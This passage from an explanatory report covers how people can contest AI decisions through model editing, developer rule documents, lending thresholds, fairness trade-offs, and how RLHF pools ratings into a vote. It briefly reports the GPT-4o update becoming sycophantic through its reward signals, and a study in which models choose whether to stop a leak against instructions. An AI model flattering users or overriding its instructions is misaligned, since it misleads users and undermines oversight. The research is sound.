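Developers can also try to correct a single fact in a model's weights. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method. The developer writes the fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Beyoncé, latest album and *Cowboy Carter*. The developer then turns the first two into a prompt, "Beyoncé's latest album is", and adjusts the weights in small steps, often no more than 20 to 40, until the model gives the new answer. Finally, the developer checks that answers that depend on the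 new fact have changed and that unrelated answers have stayed the same.

Edits tend to fail on the related answers. To measure this, Hase and colleagues trained a model from scratch on sentences about an artificial world where some facts made others more likely. For instance, someone who had studied at a school of architecture would probably be an architect. Because the researchers had designed this world, they could calculate how probable each related fact should become after an edit. The edited model's probabilities consistently differed from the correct ones. A developer might teach Rosa's chatbot that winter contracts count as income, and the chatbot might still tell a hotel worker with such a contract that she earns nothing in winter.

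Outside an artificial world, people often can't say what the related answers should be. If an editor teaches a model that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau come from the same country, the edit doesn't settle whether both are American, both Canadian or both something else. If a model learns that a newly discovered animal has a backbone, it should revise its estimate of whether the animal is venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. The right conclusion also depends on what the model already believes, so two models might correctly respond to the same fact in different ways.

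Hase and colleagues also point out that an edit normally comes without a source or supporting evidence, so the model has nothing to judge it by. Developers want a model to accept their own corrections, however surprising, and to resist false ones from users, but researchers don't usually specify which of these abilities a test of editing measures. Most of the tests also replace true answers with false ones, although earlier research found it harder to correct a model's mistakes than to give it new ones. Published success rates may therefore overstate an objector's chances of getting a mistake corrected.

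A language model also may not have one set of beliefs to edit. It learned from many authors who disagreed, and it may reproduce different authors' views in different contexts, so an edit that works for one way of asking a question might fail for another.

These arguments are strongest against edits with wide consequences. The lender can list most of what follows from its policy on winter contracts and check those answers one by one. But it could do the same after changing its system prompt, which is easier to read, reverse and show to Rosa than an edit.

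### Changing the rules a model learns from

An objection to a model's general behaviour, such as its tendency to give in, calls for a change to the developer's written rules. OpenAI has the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. The Model Spec ranks instructions by their source. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, describes this ranking as a chain of command with five levels.

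A published rule changes a trained model only after the developer turns the rule into training material. OpenAI says it considers agreement with the Model Spec when it designs reward signals, along with correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. Anthropic uses its constitution to generate example conversations, rankings of responses and guidance for particular situations. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026) says these then inform updates to the model. For a rule about false premises, a developer could generate conversations in which users assume something untrue, rank the responses by how well they follow the rule, and train the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones.

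Earlier versions of Anthropic's constitution listed standalone rules, while the version published in January 2026 also explains the reasons for them. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic argues that explaining the reasons makes good values more likely to develop in training. An explained rule is also easier to contest, because a critic can show that it doesn't serve its stated purpose.

OpenAI and Anthropic both revise the texts that guide their models. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes made on 18 August 2026: the company clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, added a section on being clear about what they can and can't do, and removed guidance that applied only to older models. Anthropic calls its constitution a "living document". The Decoder reports that the company asked experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology for feedback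 and consulted earlier Claude models. Some specialised Claude models don't fully follow the constitution, so an amendment may not affect everyone who uses those models.

Anthropic has released its constitution without copyright restrictions, and OpenAI has done the same with a version of the Model Spec, so anyone may copy and adapt them. A union could rewrite the rules on financial advice and train an open model on the new version. But that wouldn't change the model behind Rosa's chatbot. Even when a developer consults the public about its rules, the developer decides which changes to adopt.

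The companies are more confident that changing the text changes a model's behaviour than their evidence justifies. Anthropic says the constitution's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior", but admits that Claude may not always live up to it. OpenAI has published early results on how well its models follow the Model Spec across a broad range of scenarios, and reports progress over time. These results help identify rules that models break. But a newer model might follow the same rules better because it is more capable or had better training data, so a rising score doesn't show what effect an amendment had.

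The GPT-4o update is evidence that written rules aren't enough to control a language model's behavior. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the update, but the model became more sycophantic because OpenAI had changed its reward signals. Someone who wanted less flattery and asked for a rule against it would have been asking for a rule that already existed.

A developer could measure the effect of an amendment by training two copies of a model that differ only in the amended rule, then comparing their answers where the rule applies and where it shouldn't matter. Outsiders can do less. They could put questions with false premises to OpenAI models from before and after the August 2026 revision, but the company will have changed much else in between, so a difference in the answers wouldn't show that the new wording caused it.

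## When people dispute the goal rather than the facts

Even if a developer could measure the effect of every amendment, it would still have to decide which rules to adopt, and its users may want different ones. A lender and its applicants can likewise accept every prediction the lender's model makes and still disagree about which rules the lender should adopt.

### One estimate and two thresholds

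The lender's threshold of 0.8 comes from the formula l/(g + l), where g is the gain from a repaid loan (here 1) and l is the loss from a default (here 4). *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows that any sensible table of costs for two decisions and two outcomes reduces to a single threshold like this one.

Suppose a community group also counts what a repaid loan is worth to the borrower, and puts this at 3. Then g is 4 and the threshold is 0.5. For an applicant with an estimate of 0.65, both calculate correctly, but the lender expects 0.65 × 1 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.75 and refuses, while the community group expects 0.65 × 4 − 0.35 × 4 = 1.2 and would grant the loan.

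More data can't settle this disagreement. If new facts moved this applicant's estimate to 0.85 or 0.45, the two sides would agree about her but still disagree about everyone between 0.5 and 0.8. A different mix of applicants wouldn't help either. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) notes that the best threshold depends on the costs and on how scores relate to outcomes, not on how many people have each score.

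The community group has to answer a factual question that the lender can ignore, which is how much a default harms the borrower. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) notes that a borrower who defaults pays fees and penalties and finds it harder to get credit later. If the group counts this harm as 2, l rises to 6 and the threshold to 0.6, so the group would still lend to the applicant at 0.65. It would refuse her only if it put the harm above about 3.4.

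The two sides might also agree on a different loan. If the applicant paid an extra 1.2 in interest, the lender would expect a slight gain, and she would gain 1.8 instead of 3 if she repaid. But higher payments could make her more likely to default, and the community group may object to charging poorer people more for credit.

### Predicting costs instead of needs

People can also disagree about what a model should predict. Many American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm that predicted the cost of each patient's care. They compared its scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

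Patients above the 97th percentile of scores qualified automatically for the hospital's programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so someone who checked it only against recorded costs would have found little wrong with it. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The difference in health arose because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

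To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same records, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

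| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital that mainly wants to find expensive patients would choose the model in the top row, and one that wants to find the sickest would choose the model in the bottom row. More accurate predictions of cost wouldn't resolve a disagreement between them.

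In this case the objection was largely factual, because the algorithm's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs. Its manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the target to an index that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758. But the programmes are also meant to save money, so somebody still has to decide how much weight to give health and how much to give cost.

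Human review did little to correct the problem. Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. The researchers calculated that choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%.

### Fairness measures that conflict

People who agree on the target can still disagree about how to tell whether a model is fair to two groups. Suppose the lender's model gives every applicant an estimate of either 0.9 or 0.4, and both estimates are accurate for homeowners and for renters. The lender approves everyone at 0.9, which includes 800 of 1,000 homeowners but only 400 of 1,000 renters.

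| | Homeowners | Renters |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 720 of 800 (90%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| Would repay, but the lender refuses them | 80 of 800 (10%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |
| Would default, but the lender approves them | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

The lender can defend its model by pointing out that an estimate of 0.9 means the same for a renter as for a homeowner. Renters can reply, also correctly, that the lender refuses reliable renters four times as often as reliable homeowners.

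The lender can't fix this by building a better model of the same kind. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that connects these rates. For loans, let r be the share of a group that would repay, v the share of its approved applicants who repay, and m the share of its reliable applicants whom the lender refuses. Then

share of defaulters approved = r/(1 − r) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

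For homeowners this gives 4 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.4, and for renters 1.5 × 1/9 × 0.6 = 0.1. If v is the same in both groups but r differs, they can't have both the same m and the same share of defaulters approved, unless every approved applicant repays.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result about the scores themselves, whatever the threshold. They consider three conditions:

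1. Scores are calibrated within each group, so 90% of the renters with a score of 0.9 repay, and so do 90% of the homeowners.
2. People who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
3. People who would default have the same average score in both groups.

A model can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or both groups repay at the same rate. In the example, reliable homeowners score 0.85 on average and reliable renters score 0.70, so the model fails the second condition. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a model can come close to meeting all three only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups repay at almost the same rate. The result also applies to scores that people assign.

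These results explain much of the dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The program's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova analysed records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found support for both claims. The recorded rate of reoffending was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance in the errors was unavoidable. If policing inflated the difference between those rates, part of the conflict would be factual, and the rest would be a choice between two ideas of fairness.

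That choice can be expensive. To refuse only 10% of reliable renters, as it does with homeowners, the lender would have to approve 450 of the 600 renters who have estimates of 0.4. Of these, 180 would repay and 270 would default, for a net loss of 900 units, which is more than the 600 the lender currently earns from both groups together. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) proves that the best way to meet several fairness requirements is still to use thresholds, but that each group may need a different one. The law may forbid different thresholds if the groups are races.

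Renters might not benefit either. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, warns that lending to people who can't repay may damage their credit records and widen the gap between groups. A renters' association would have to weigh the 180 good loans against the harm to the 270 renters who default.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

A lender may have many equally accurate models that refuse loans to different people, a situation called predictive multiplicity. By choosing among these models, the lender can sometimes treat a group better without losing accuracy.

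1. Fit many models and measure each one's error on records that it wasn't trained on.
2. Keep every model whose error is within a small margin, ε, of the lowest.
3. Measure how each remaining model treats the group in question.
4. Use the model that treats the group best.

Suppose a lender's most accurate model is wrong about 15.0% of past borrowers, and the lender keeps every model that is wrong about no more than 15.5%. The one it currently uses would refuse 30% of reliable seasonal workers, while another it keeps would refuse only 18%. Fazelpour argues that it is a mistake to assume in advance that a fairer model must be less accurate.

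The method fails when no model is both accurate enough and fair enough. Suppose a union wants the lender to refuse no more than 10% of reliable seasonal workers, and the most accurate fitted model that meets this limit is wrong about 17% of borrowers. With the models it has, the lender must either accept more errors or turn the union down. Better data or a different type of model might meet both requirements, so the lender can't conclude from the models it has fitted that no suitable model exists.

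Some people can also lose when overall accuracy stays the same. If seasonal workers make up 10% of borrowers and the error rate for them falls by 9 percentage points, the error rate for everyone else must rise by 1 point to keep overall accuracy unchanged. The same number of errors can also cost the lender different amounts. If a model makes 100 fewer wrongful refusals but approves 100 more people who default, it is just as accurate as before, but the lender loses a net 300 units.

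Choosing ε is also partly a value judgment. A margin of half a percentage point means 50 more mistakes per 10,000 borrowers, and a larger margin would give the lender more models to choose from. But if two of those models disagree about many people, the lender should first run the Reconcile procedure on them, which could leave less room for a choice based on values.

The most accurate model may not lead to the most accurate decisions. Fazelpour gives an example with two equally common types of case, where lower scores mean fewer or less serious mistakes. One model scores 0.50 on both types. Another scores 0.45 on the first and 0.65 on the second, which averages to a worse 0.55. A human expert scores 0.75 on the first and 0.45 on the second. If each case goes to whichever of the two, model or expert, handles that type better, the expert and the more accurate model average 0.475, while the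 expert and the less accurate model average 0.45. A lender that employs loan officers may therefore make better decisions with a less accurate model, if it knows which cases to send to the officers.

### Finding out what a dispute is about

A simple way to tell whether a dispute is about goals or facts is to ask both sides about imaginary applicants whose chances of repaying are given. If the lender and a union would both refuse someone with a 70% chance and both grant a loan to someone with a 90% chance, their dispute about seasonal workers is probably about how likely those workers are to repay. If they disagree about the imaginary applicants too, they have different goals.

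The lender and the union can then combine each side's estimates with each side's threshold. Suppose the lender puts an applicant at 0.7 and the union puts her at 0.9, while the lender wants a threshold of 0.8 and the union wants 0.5. Three of the four combinations give her the loan, so the union can win her case by proving its estimate right, without changing the lender's goals. For an applicant whom both sides put at 0.6, only a lower threshold would help. Sorting the disputed cases this way shows how many depend on the goal.

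Both sides should also check that the recorded outcome measures what they care about. Fazelpour argues that accuracy and fairness can appear to conflict because the recorded outcome is a worse measure for one group than for another, as costs were for Black patients. Compromising between the two would then be a mistake, because a better measure could improve both. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a tool, AEquity, on this problem, using 1,024 patients and the three outcomes in the table above. It reports that the tool can identify the outcome that minimises bias even in small samples. Someone still has to propose the outcomes and decide how much reducing racial bias matters compared with the programme's other aims.

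*CACTUS* (Das and Endert, 2021) describes a program that displays a user's objectives for a model, highlights those that conflict, and lets the user adjust them and retrain the model. The program can detect some conflicts before training, such as when a user requires a set of pictures to have the label "dog" and also marks some of them as good examples of cats. Others appear only after training, for instance if a model can't do well both on the user's most important examples and on the data as a whole. Participants in a user study found the program very effective at showing them conflicts. But a conflict that appears after training doesn't prove that the goals are incompatible, because it may come from poor data or an unsuitable model.

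CACTUS checks objectives that a user has already written in a form a computer can use. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) try to find disagreements between people, such as surgeons and patients, by having a language model assess risks from each one's point of view. They found conflicts over 20 of 30 risks in fraud detection, 14 of 25 in self-driving cars and 10 of 47 in medical diagnosis. No real surgeons or patients took part. The figures depend heavily on the method, which counts a conflict if any two of the eight or nine simulated people disagree. The method also words the question in different ways for each simulated person. It ignores wordings that produce no risks and marks a risk as present only if all the others produce it, so some of the conflicts may come from the wording.

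The explanations may be more useful than the counts. The program looks for cases in which one simulated person calls something a risk for a reason similar to one that another sets aside. For example, one might see no risk if a human reviews every decision, while another sees a risk despite the review. A hospital could use this to decide what to ask real patients and surgeons. If they disagreed about how often reviewers catch errors, the hospital could collect evidence. If they agreed on how often but still disagreed about the risk, it would need to ask how many errors each side would accept.

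### Whether a goal can be mistaken

An objection to a model's goal can be wrong if it depends on a false belief. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that a desire is unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or when someone chooses means that won't achieve it. The community group wants a threshold of 0.5 because it believes a repaid loan is worth 3 to the borrower. If the group learned that most borrowers gain almost nothing, it would have a reason to change its threshold without changing its values.

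People can also make mistakes in stating what they value. Elkan warns against measuring costs and benefits from different starting points. Suppose the community group counts a gain of 4 when the lender approves a reliable applicant and a loss of 4 when it refuses one. The group's threshold falls to 4/(4 + 4 + 4), or about 0.33, because it has counted the same benefit twice. If it measures everything from the applicant's and lender's position before the decision, a refusal counts as 0 and the threshold returns to 0.5. Someone who demands all three conditions that Kleinberg and colleagues studied may be making a different mistake, since usually no model can meet all three at once.

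Some philosophers think that reasons can correct values more deeply than this. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls describes reflective equilibrium, a method in which people compare their principles with their judgments about particular cases and revise either until they fit together. Suppose a manager says that only the lender's money should count. Someone asks whether he would make a profitable loan to an applicant with a 10% chance of defaulting and losing her home. If he says no, he already gives some weight to borrowers' interests. He then has to explain why he counts their losses but not their gains, or change his mind about one of the two. He might answer that a lender has a stronger duty to avoid harm than to provide benefits. The community group could challenge that answer, but the two sides would then be debating reasons and not just stating conflicting preferences.

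This method may not bring everyone to the same view. A manager who would make the loan anyway and a community group that counts borrowers' gains in full are both consistent. Moral realists, who believe there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, can say that at least one of them is still wrong, just as a consistent astrologer can be wrong about the planets. But even if the realists are right, the two sides have nothing like repayment records to show who is wrong. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argues that reasonable people can keep disagreeing because they weigh the same considerations differently, partly as a result of their different life experiences.

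Norman Daniels and James Sabin argue that people have no agreed principle for settling some questions in health care, such as how far to favour the sickest patients over those who would benefit most from treatment. They conclude that institutions should use a fair process, with public reasons and a way to appeal. On this view, the patients in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues could be entitled to a say in how an index weighs health against cost, even if no argument could prove one set of weights correct.

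Rawls distinguishes between two kinds of fair procedure. A criminal trial aims to convict the guilty, and because guilt doesn't depend on the verdict, even a fair trial can get it wrong. With a series of fair bets, there is no independent standard for who should end up with the money, so the result is fair because the betting was. If choosing a threshold is like a trial, the community group can accept a fair panel's decision and still argue that it was mistaken. If it is like a bet, the group can object only to how the panel reached its decision.

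Not every dispute over goals should be treated as a bet. A majority of borrowers could vote to ignore seasonal workers' interests, and the workers would have a good objection even if everyone had an equal vote. People also need reasons for choosing one procedure over another and for deciding who may take part. The two sides may still disagree over the threshold after correcting their factual errors and inconsistencies. If a panel they both accept then sets the threshold at 0.7, the community group can comply while trying to persuade the next panel to lower it.

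## Combining conflicting goals in one model, or making several

Unlike a panel that sets a lender's threshold, developers of language models often settle disagreements without meaning to. They ask many people which of two answers is better, pool the replies and train one model on them. If the raters want different things, the training has to favour some of them over others, and how it does so amounts to a voting rule.

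### How pooled ratings become a vote

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer uses the raters' comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score u. The usual formula assumes that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

The developer picks the scores that make the recorded comparisons most likely, then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers. The formula has one score for each answer and no term for the rater, so it treats disagreement between raters as noise.

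Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's ratings but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They prove that the fitted scores then rank answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. To find an answer's Borda count, take the share of raters who prefer it to each of the other answers and add up the shares. (Averaging them gives the same ranking.)

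Suppose a lender rejects a loan applicant, and she asks its chatbot what to do. Answer A explains how to improve her chances next time, answer C explains how to appeal, and answer B does both. Sixty percent of the raters rank A first, B second and C third. The other 40% rank B first, C second and A third.

| | Prefer it to A | Prefer it to B | Prefer it to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
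| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

B wins, although a majority prefers A.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the general result. When the scores fit the comparisons as well as possible, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If the scores predicted too few wins for B, raising B's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answer with the most actual wins gets the highest score. In the example, the best-fitting scores are 0 for B, about −0.31 for A and about −1.55 for C. These scores predict that 58% of people would choose B over A, but only 40% do.

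The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to come up, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models generalise from a few comparisons, so they follow the Borda count only approximately. Later training can also turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in how often the model writes each answer. In the standard formula, training multiplies the odds of writing B instead of A by e^(β × gap), where the gap is B's score minus A's and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the original model wrote A and B equally often and β were 10, the trained model would write B about 21 times as often as A.

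### Who could object to the result

The 60% could object that A would beat either of the other answers in a straight vote. Supporters of B could reply that everyone ranks B first or second, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broad acceptability over strong support, and mention the classic criticism that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

Another objection is that the result depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A would beat B by 60% to 40%. Near-copies can also change the winner, and language models produce many of them because they can phrase the same answer in different ways. If raters also compared a slightly clumsier version of A, which everyone ranked just below the original, A would win by 2.2 to 1.8, even though nobody had changed how they ranked A, B and C.

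Many developers replace a split vote on two answers with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model, which can change which answer comes first. According to Halpern and colleagues, the replacement turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many of these majority votes they win. A wins two and B wins one, so A comes first.

People could also complain that comparisons don't record how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Training on their ratings makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money. The researchers also prove that no method can always determine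 from comparisons alone which answer has the highest average benefit, however many comparisons it has.

Their partial remedy is to have the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer, which is wide when raters disagree. They tried this on a dataset in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, without labeling which were which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. When they instead used a score near the bottom of each answer's range, the figure fell to 13%, and accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. But using the bottom of the range is another voting rule, under which a small group that strongly dislikes an answer can come close to vetoing it.

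### What each rule does to a minority

Suppose the lender could measure how much each answer helps people, on a scale from 0 to 10. For each person in the majority, A is worth 10, B 6 and C 0. For each person in the minority, A is worth 0, B 5 and C 4.

| Rule | Answer chosen | Benefit to each person in the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | A | 0 |
| Highest average benefit | A (6.0, against 5.6 for B) | 0 |
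| Best result for the worst-off group | B | 5 |
| Favourite answer of a rater drawn at random | A 60% of the time, B 40% | 2 on average |

Majority rule does not count how much the minority would gain from B. Choosing by average benefit does, so B would win if it were worth more than 6 to each person in the minority. Average benefit protects minorities with a lot at stake, such as the students who need the Pell Grant, but can still leave a minority with nothing. It also requires a way to compare one person's benefit with another's.

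To protect the worst-off group, a developer could fit a separate reward model for each group and train the language model to raise whichever group's average score is lowest. Rawls argued that a society's basic institutions should give the worst off a similar priority. Applied strictly, the rule would require taking 4 units from each of 99 people to give one person an extra 0.1, as long as that person was still the worst off. Somebody also has to decide which groups to count, and the rule doesn't protect a badly served group that they leave out.

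Random choice keeps the majority from outvoting the minority every time. But two applicants with the same question may get different advice, and neither can find a reason for the difference. The rule also never chooses a compromise that is everyone's second choice and nobody's first.

### Choosing whose judgments to simulate

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let the operator of a model decide whose judgments count. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. They trained a model on these ratings and on information about the raters, such as their race, gender and politics, to predict how each of 17,280 raters would score a new comment.

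The operator describes who should fill the 12 jury seats, for example six women and six men. The program draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts the score each juror would give the comment, and averages the scores within each jury. It calls the comment toxic if the median of the 100 averages is at least 1.

The choice of jurors can decide the outcome. Suppose the program predicts that women would give a comment a toxicity score of 1.6 and men 0.5. A jury of five women and seven men averages 0.96, so the program classifies the comment as not toxic. Replacing one man with a woman raises the average to 1.05, and the classification changes to toxic. The program can find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse the verdict, much as a counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a person's data that would reverse a decision.

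Gordon and colleagues' model was off by 0.61 points on average when predicting individual ratings, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives one score for everybody. The standard model did worst for Black raters, with an error of 1.12, which the new model reduced to 0.65. A version that was given the raters' groups, but not who they were, had an average error of 0.81, so people's views differed a good deal within each group.

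The researchers also asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed the choices of 16. The chosen juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as juries drawn from the original pool of raters would have had. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the standard model's decisions, mostly on comments that divided the raters more than usual. Some of these reversals may have come from the new model's greater accuracy, because the study compared it with a different model rather than with the same model using an ordinary jury.

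The study can't show that the new decisions were better, since there was no agreed right answer. The simulated jurors also can't discuss a comment or change one another's minds. An operator could choose jurors to get a particular result. Gordon and colleagues warn that choosing racist jurors would produce a racist model, and they recommend publishing the make-up of the jury and letting outsiders try other juries.

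A developer could now ask a general language model to play each juror instead of training a model on people's ratings, but the simulated jurors' votes may depend on how the operator words the case. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested nine leading models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors a chemical plant and must either stop a leak against instructions or wait for a legal review. The researchers worded each case in five ways without changing the facts. At the same level of risk, rewording alone changed how often a model chose a given action by up to 99 percentage points. No model passed all four consistency tests in all three jobs. The study didn't simulate juries, and three jobs are a small sample.

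### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Each of these rules has a drawback, and in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. Suppose a finite group of at least two people rank at least three options, and a rule turns their rankings into one ranking for the group. Arrow's theorem is that no rule can meet all five of these conditions:

1. It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
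2. The group's ranking is consistent, so if X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X is above Z.
3. If everyone ranks X above Y, so does the group.
4. The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two options.
5. No single person's preferences always prevail.

The Borda count breaks condition 4, because removing C reverses the order of A and B. Majority voting can break condition 2. If a third of people rank A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A reward model always meets condition 2, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C. It must therefore break one of the other conditions.

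Despite the theorem, a group may be able to make a reasonable joint choice, because a rule that fails for some combinations of preferences may work well for the ones people have. With the original 60/40 split, for example, majority voting ranks A, B and C consistently. The theorem also covers only rules based on rankings. It doesn't apply to average benefit or the worst-off rule, which use how much people gain, but comparisons alone don't supply that information.

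Disputes over a single number are often easier to settle. Suppose five panel members want thresholds of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, and each likes a threshold less the further it is from their own choice. The middle choice, 0.7, beats every other threshold in a majority vote. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, because preferences of this kind can't produce the circle that broke condition 2.

### The claim that one fair system is impossible

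In the 2026 manuscript *Unified AI alignment is impossible*, Henselmans and colleagues make the much stronger claim, as Libert and colleagues restate it, that no single system can be fairly aligned with many stakeholders. They connect the problem with paradoxes of the kind the economist Amartya Sen described in 1970.

Sen imagined a prude, a lewd man and one copy of a shocking book. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each man decides only about his own reading, the lewd man reads the book, yet both men would prefer that the prude read it instead. Letting each person decide his own affairs can therefore conflict with giving people what they all prefer.

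According to Libert and colleagues, fair aggregation is still possible when every stakeholder prefers the same option and everyone with authority permits it. This would cover very few lending decisions, because the lender and the applicants it refuses seldom want the same outcome.

Whether the stronger claim is true depends on what "fair" means. If a fair system must always respect both unanimous preferences and everyone's personal authority, Sen's paradox shows that it will sometimes fail. If it must give every stakeholder their preferred decision, it fails whenever two of them want different decisions about the same loan. But people often call a result fair even when they got less than they wanted, if they accept the procedure that produced it. Arrow's and Sen's results don't rule out the five panel members agreeing to use the middle threshold.

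In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that, apart from degenerate cases, no single policy can satisfy all groups at once when their moral judgments conflict. They add that under stronger disagreement, combining the groups' judgments can produce a policy that suits none of them. For example, if half of a chatbot's users want it to write only in English and the other half only in French, a chatbot that switches language with every sentence will annoy everyone. This is a good reason not to compromise on every disagreement, but it doesn't show that every compromise is unfair.

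The Aithos Foundation, where Henselmans and Libert work, calls a single value system for AI "both impossible and undesirable". A theorem might prove that such a system is impossible, but whether it is undesirable is a question about values. The case for using several systems is also weaker than it looks, because Sen's paradox concerns who reads the book and would still arise if each man had his own AI system to argue for him.

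### Gaining by misreporting

People who know how a developer combines their ratings can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying. Suppose the 60% majority expect B to win. They could move B from second place to last by claiming to rank A first, C second and B third. B's count would fall from 1.4 to 0.8 and C's would rise to 1.0, so A would win with 1.2. A would win even if only slightly more than a fifth of all raters lied this way.

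The minority could respond by lying too. If they claim to rank C over B over A, C beats B in every comparison and A in 40% of them. C then wins with a score of 1.4, although every rater thinks it is worse than B.

One rater among thousands has little influence, and raters may not know which answers are competing or how others will vote. Lying is a greater risk when a group can organise or one person can open many accounts. It is also easy to lie in a comparison, since a rater only has to choose the answer she likes less, and nobody can check which one she prefers.

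*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) measures the incentive to misreport as *regret*, the most a participant could gain by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay the same. If the majority in the example acts as one participant, its regret is 4 per person, because its lie changes the outcome from B, worth 6 to each member, to A, worth 10. A developer could search for profitable lies and penalise them during training, but An and Du warn that a weak search underestimates regret. The rule may then look safe even though a participant could still gain by lying.

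Other rules have similar problems. Under the average-benefit rule, people can gain by exaggerating. If the minority claimed that B was worth 10 to them instead of 5, B's average would rise from 5.6 to 7.6 and it would beat A. Under the worst-off rule, each group gains by seeming worse off than it is. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting under any rule that doesn't use chance, can choose any of at least three options and doesn't simply follow one person.

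Picking one rater at random removes the incentive to lie, because the rater who is picked does best by naming her real favourite. Using the middle of the thresholds that panel members request also removes it. A member who wants 0.5 gains nothing by asking for 0, because the middle choice is still 0.7. If the panel used the average instead, the same lie would lower the threshold from 0.68 to 0.58.

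### Separate versions for separate goals

A developer can sometimes avoid combining preferences by giving people different versions. If refused applicants could choose their own answer, the majority would take A, worth 10 to them, and the minority would take B, worth 5 to them. The average benefit would be 8, more than any single answer could achieve. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts separate systems when people's use of them has very little effect on anyone else.

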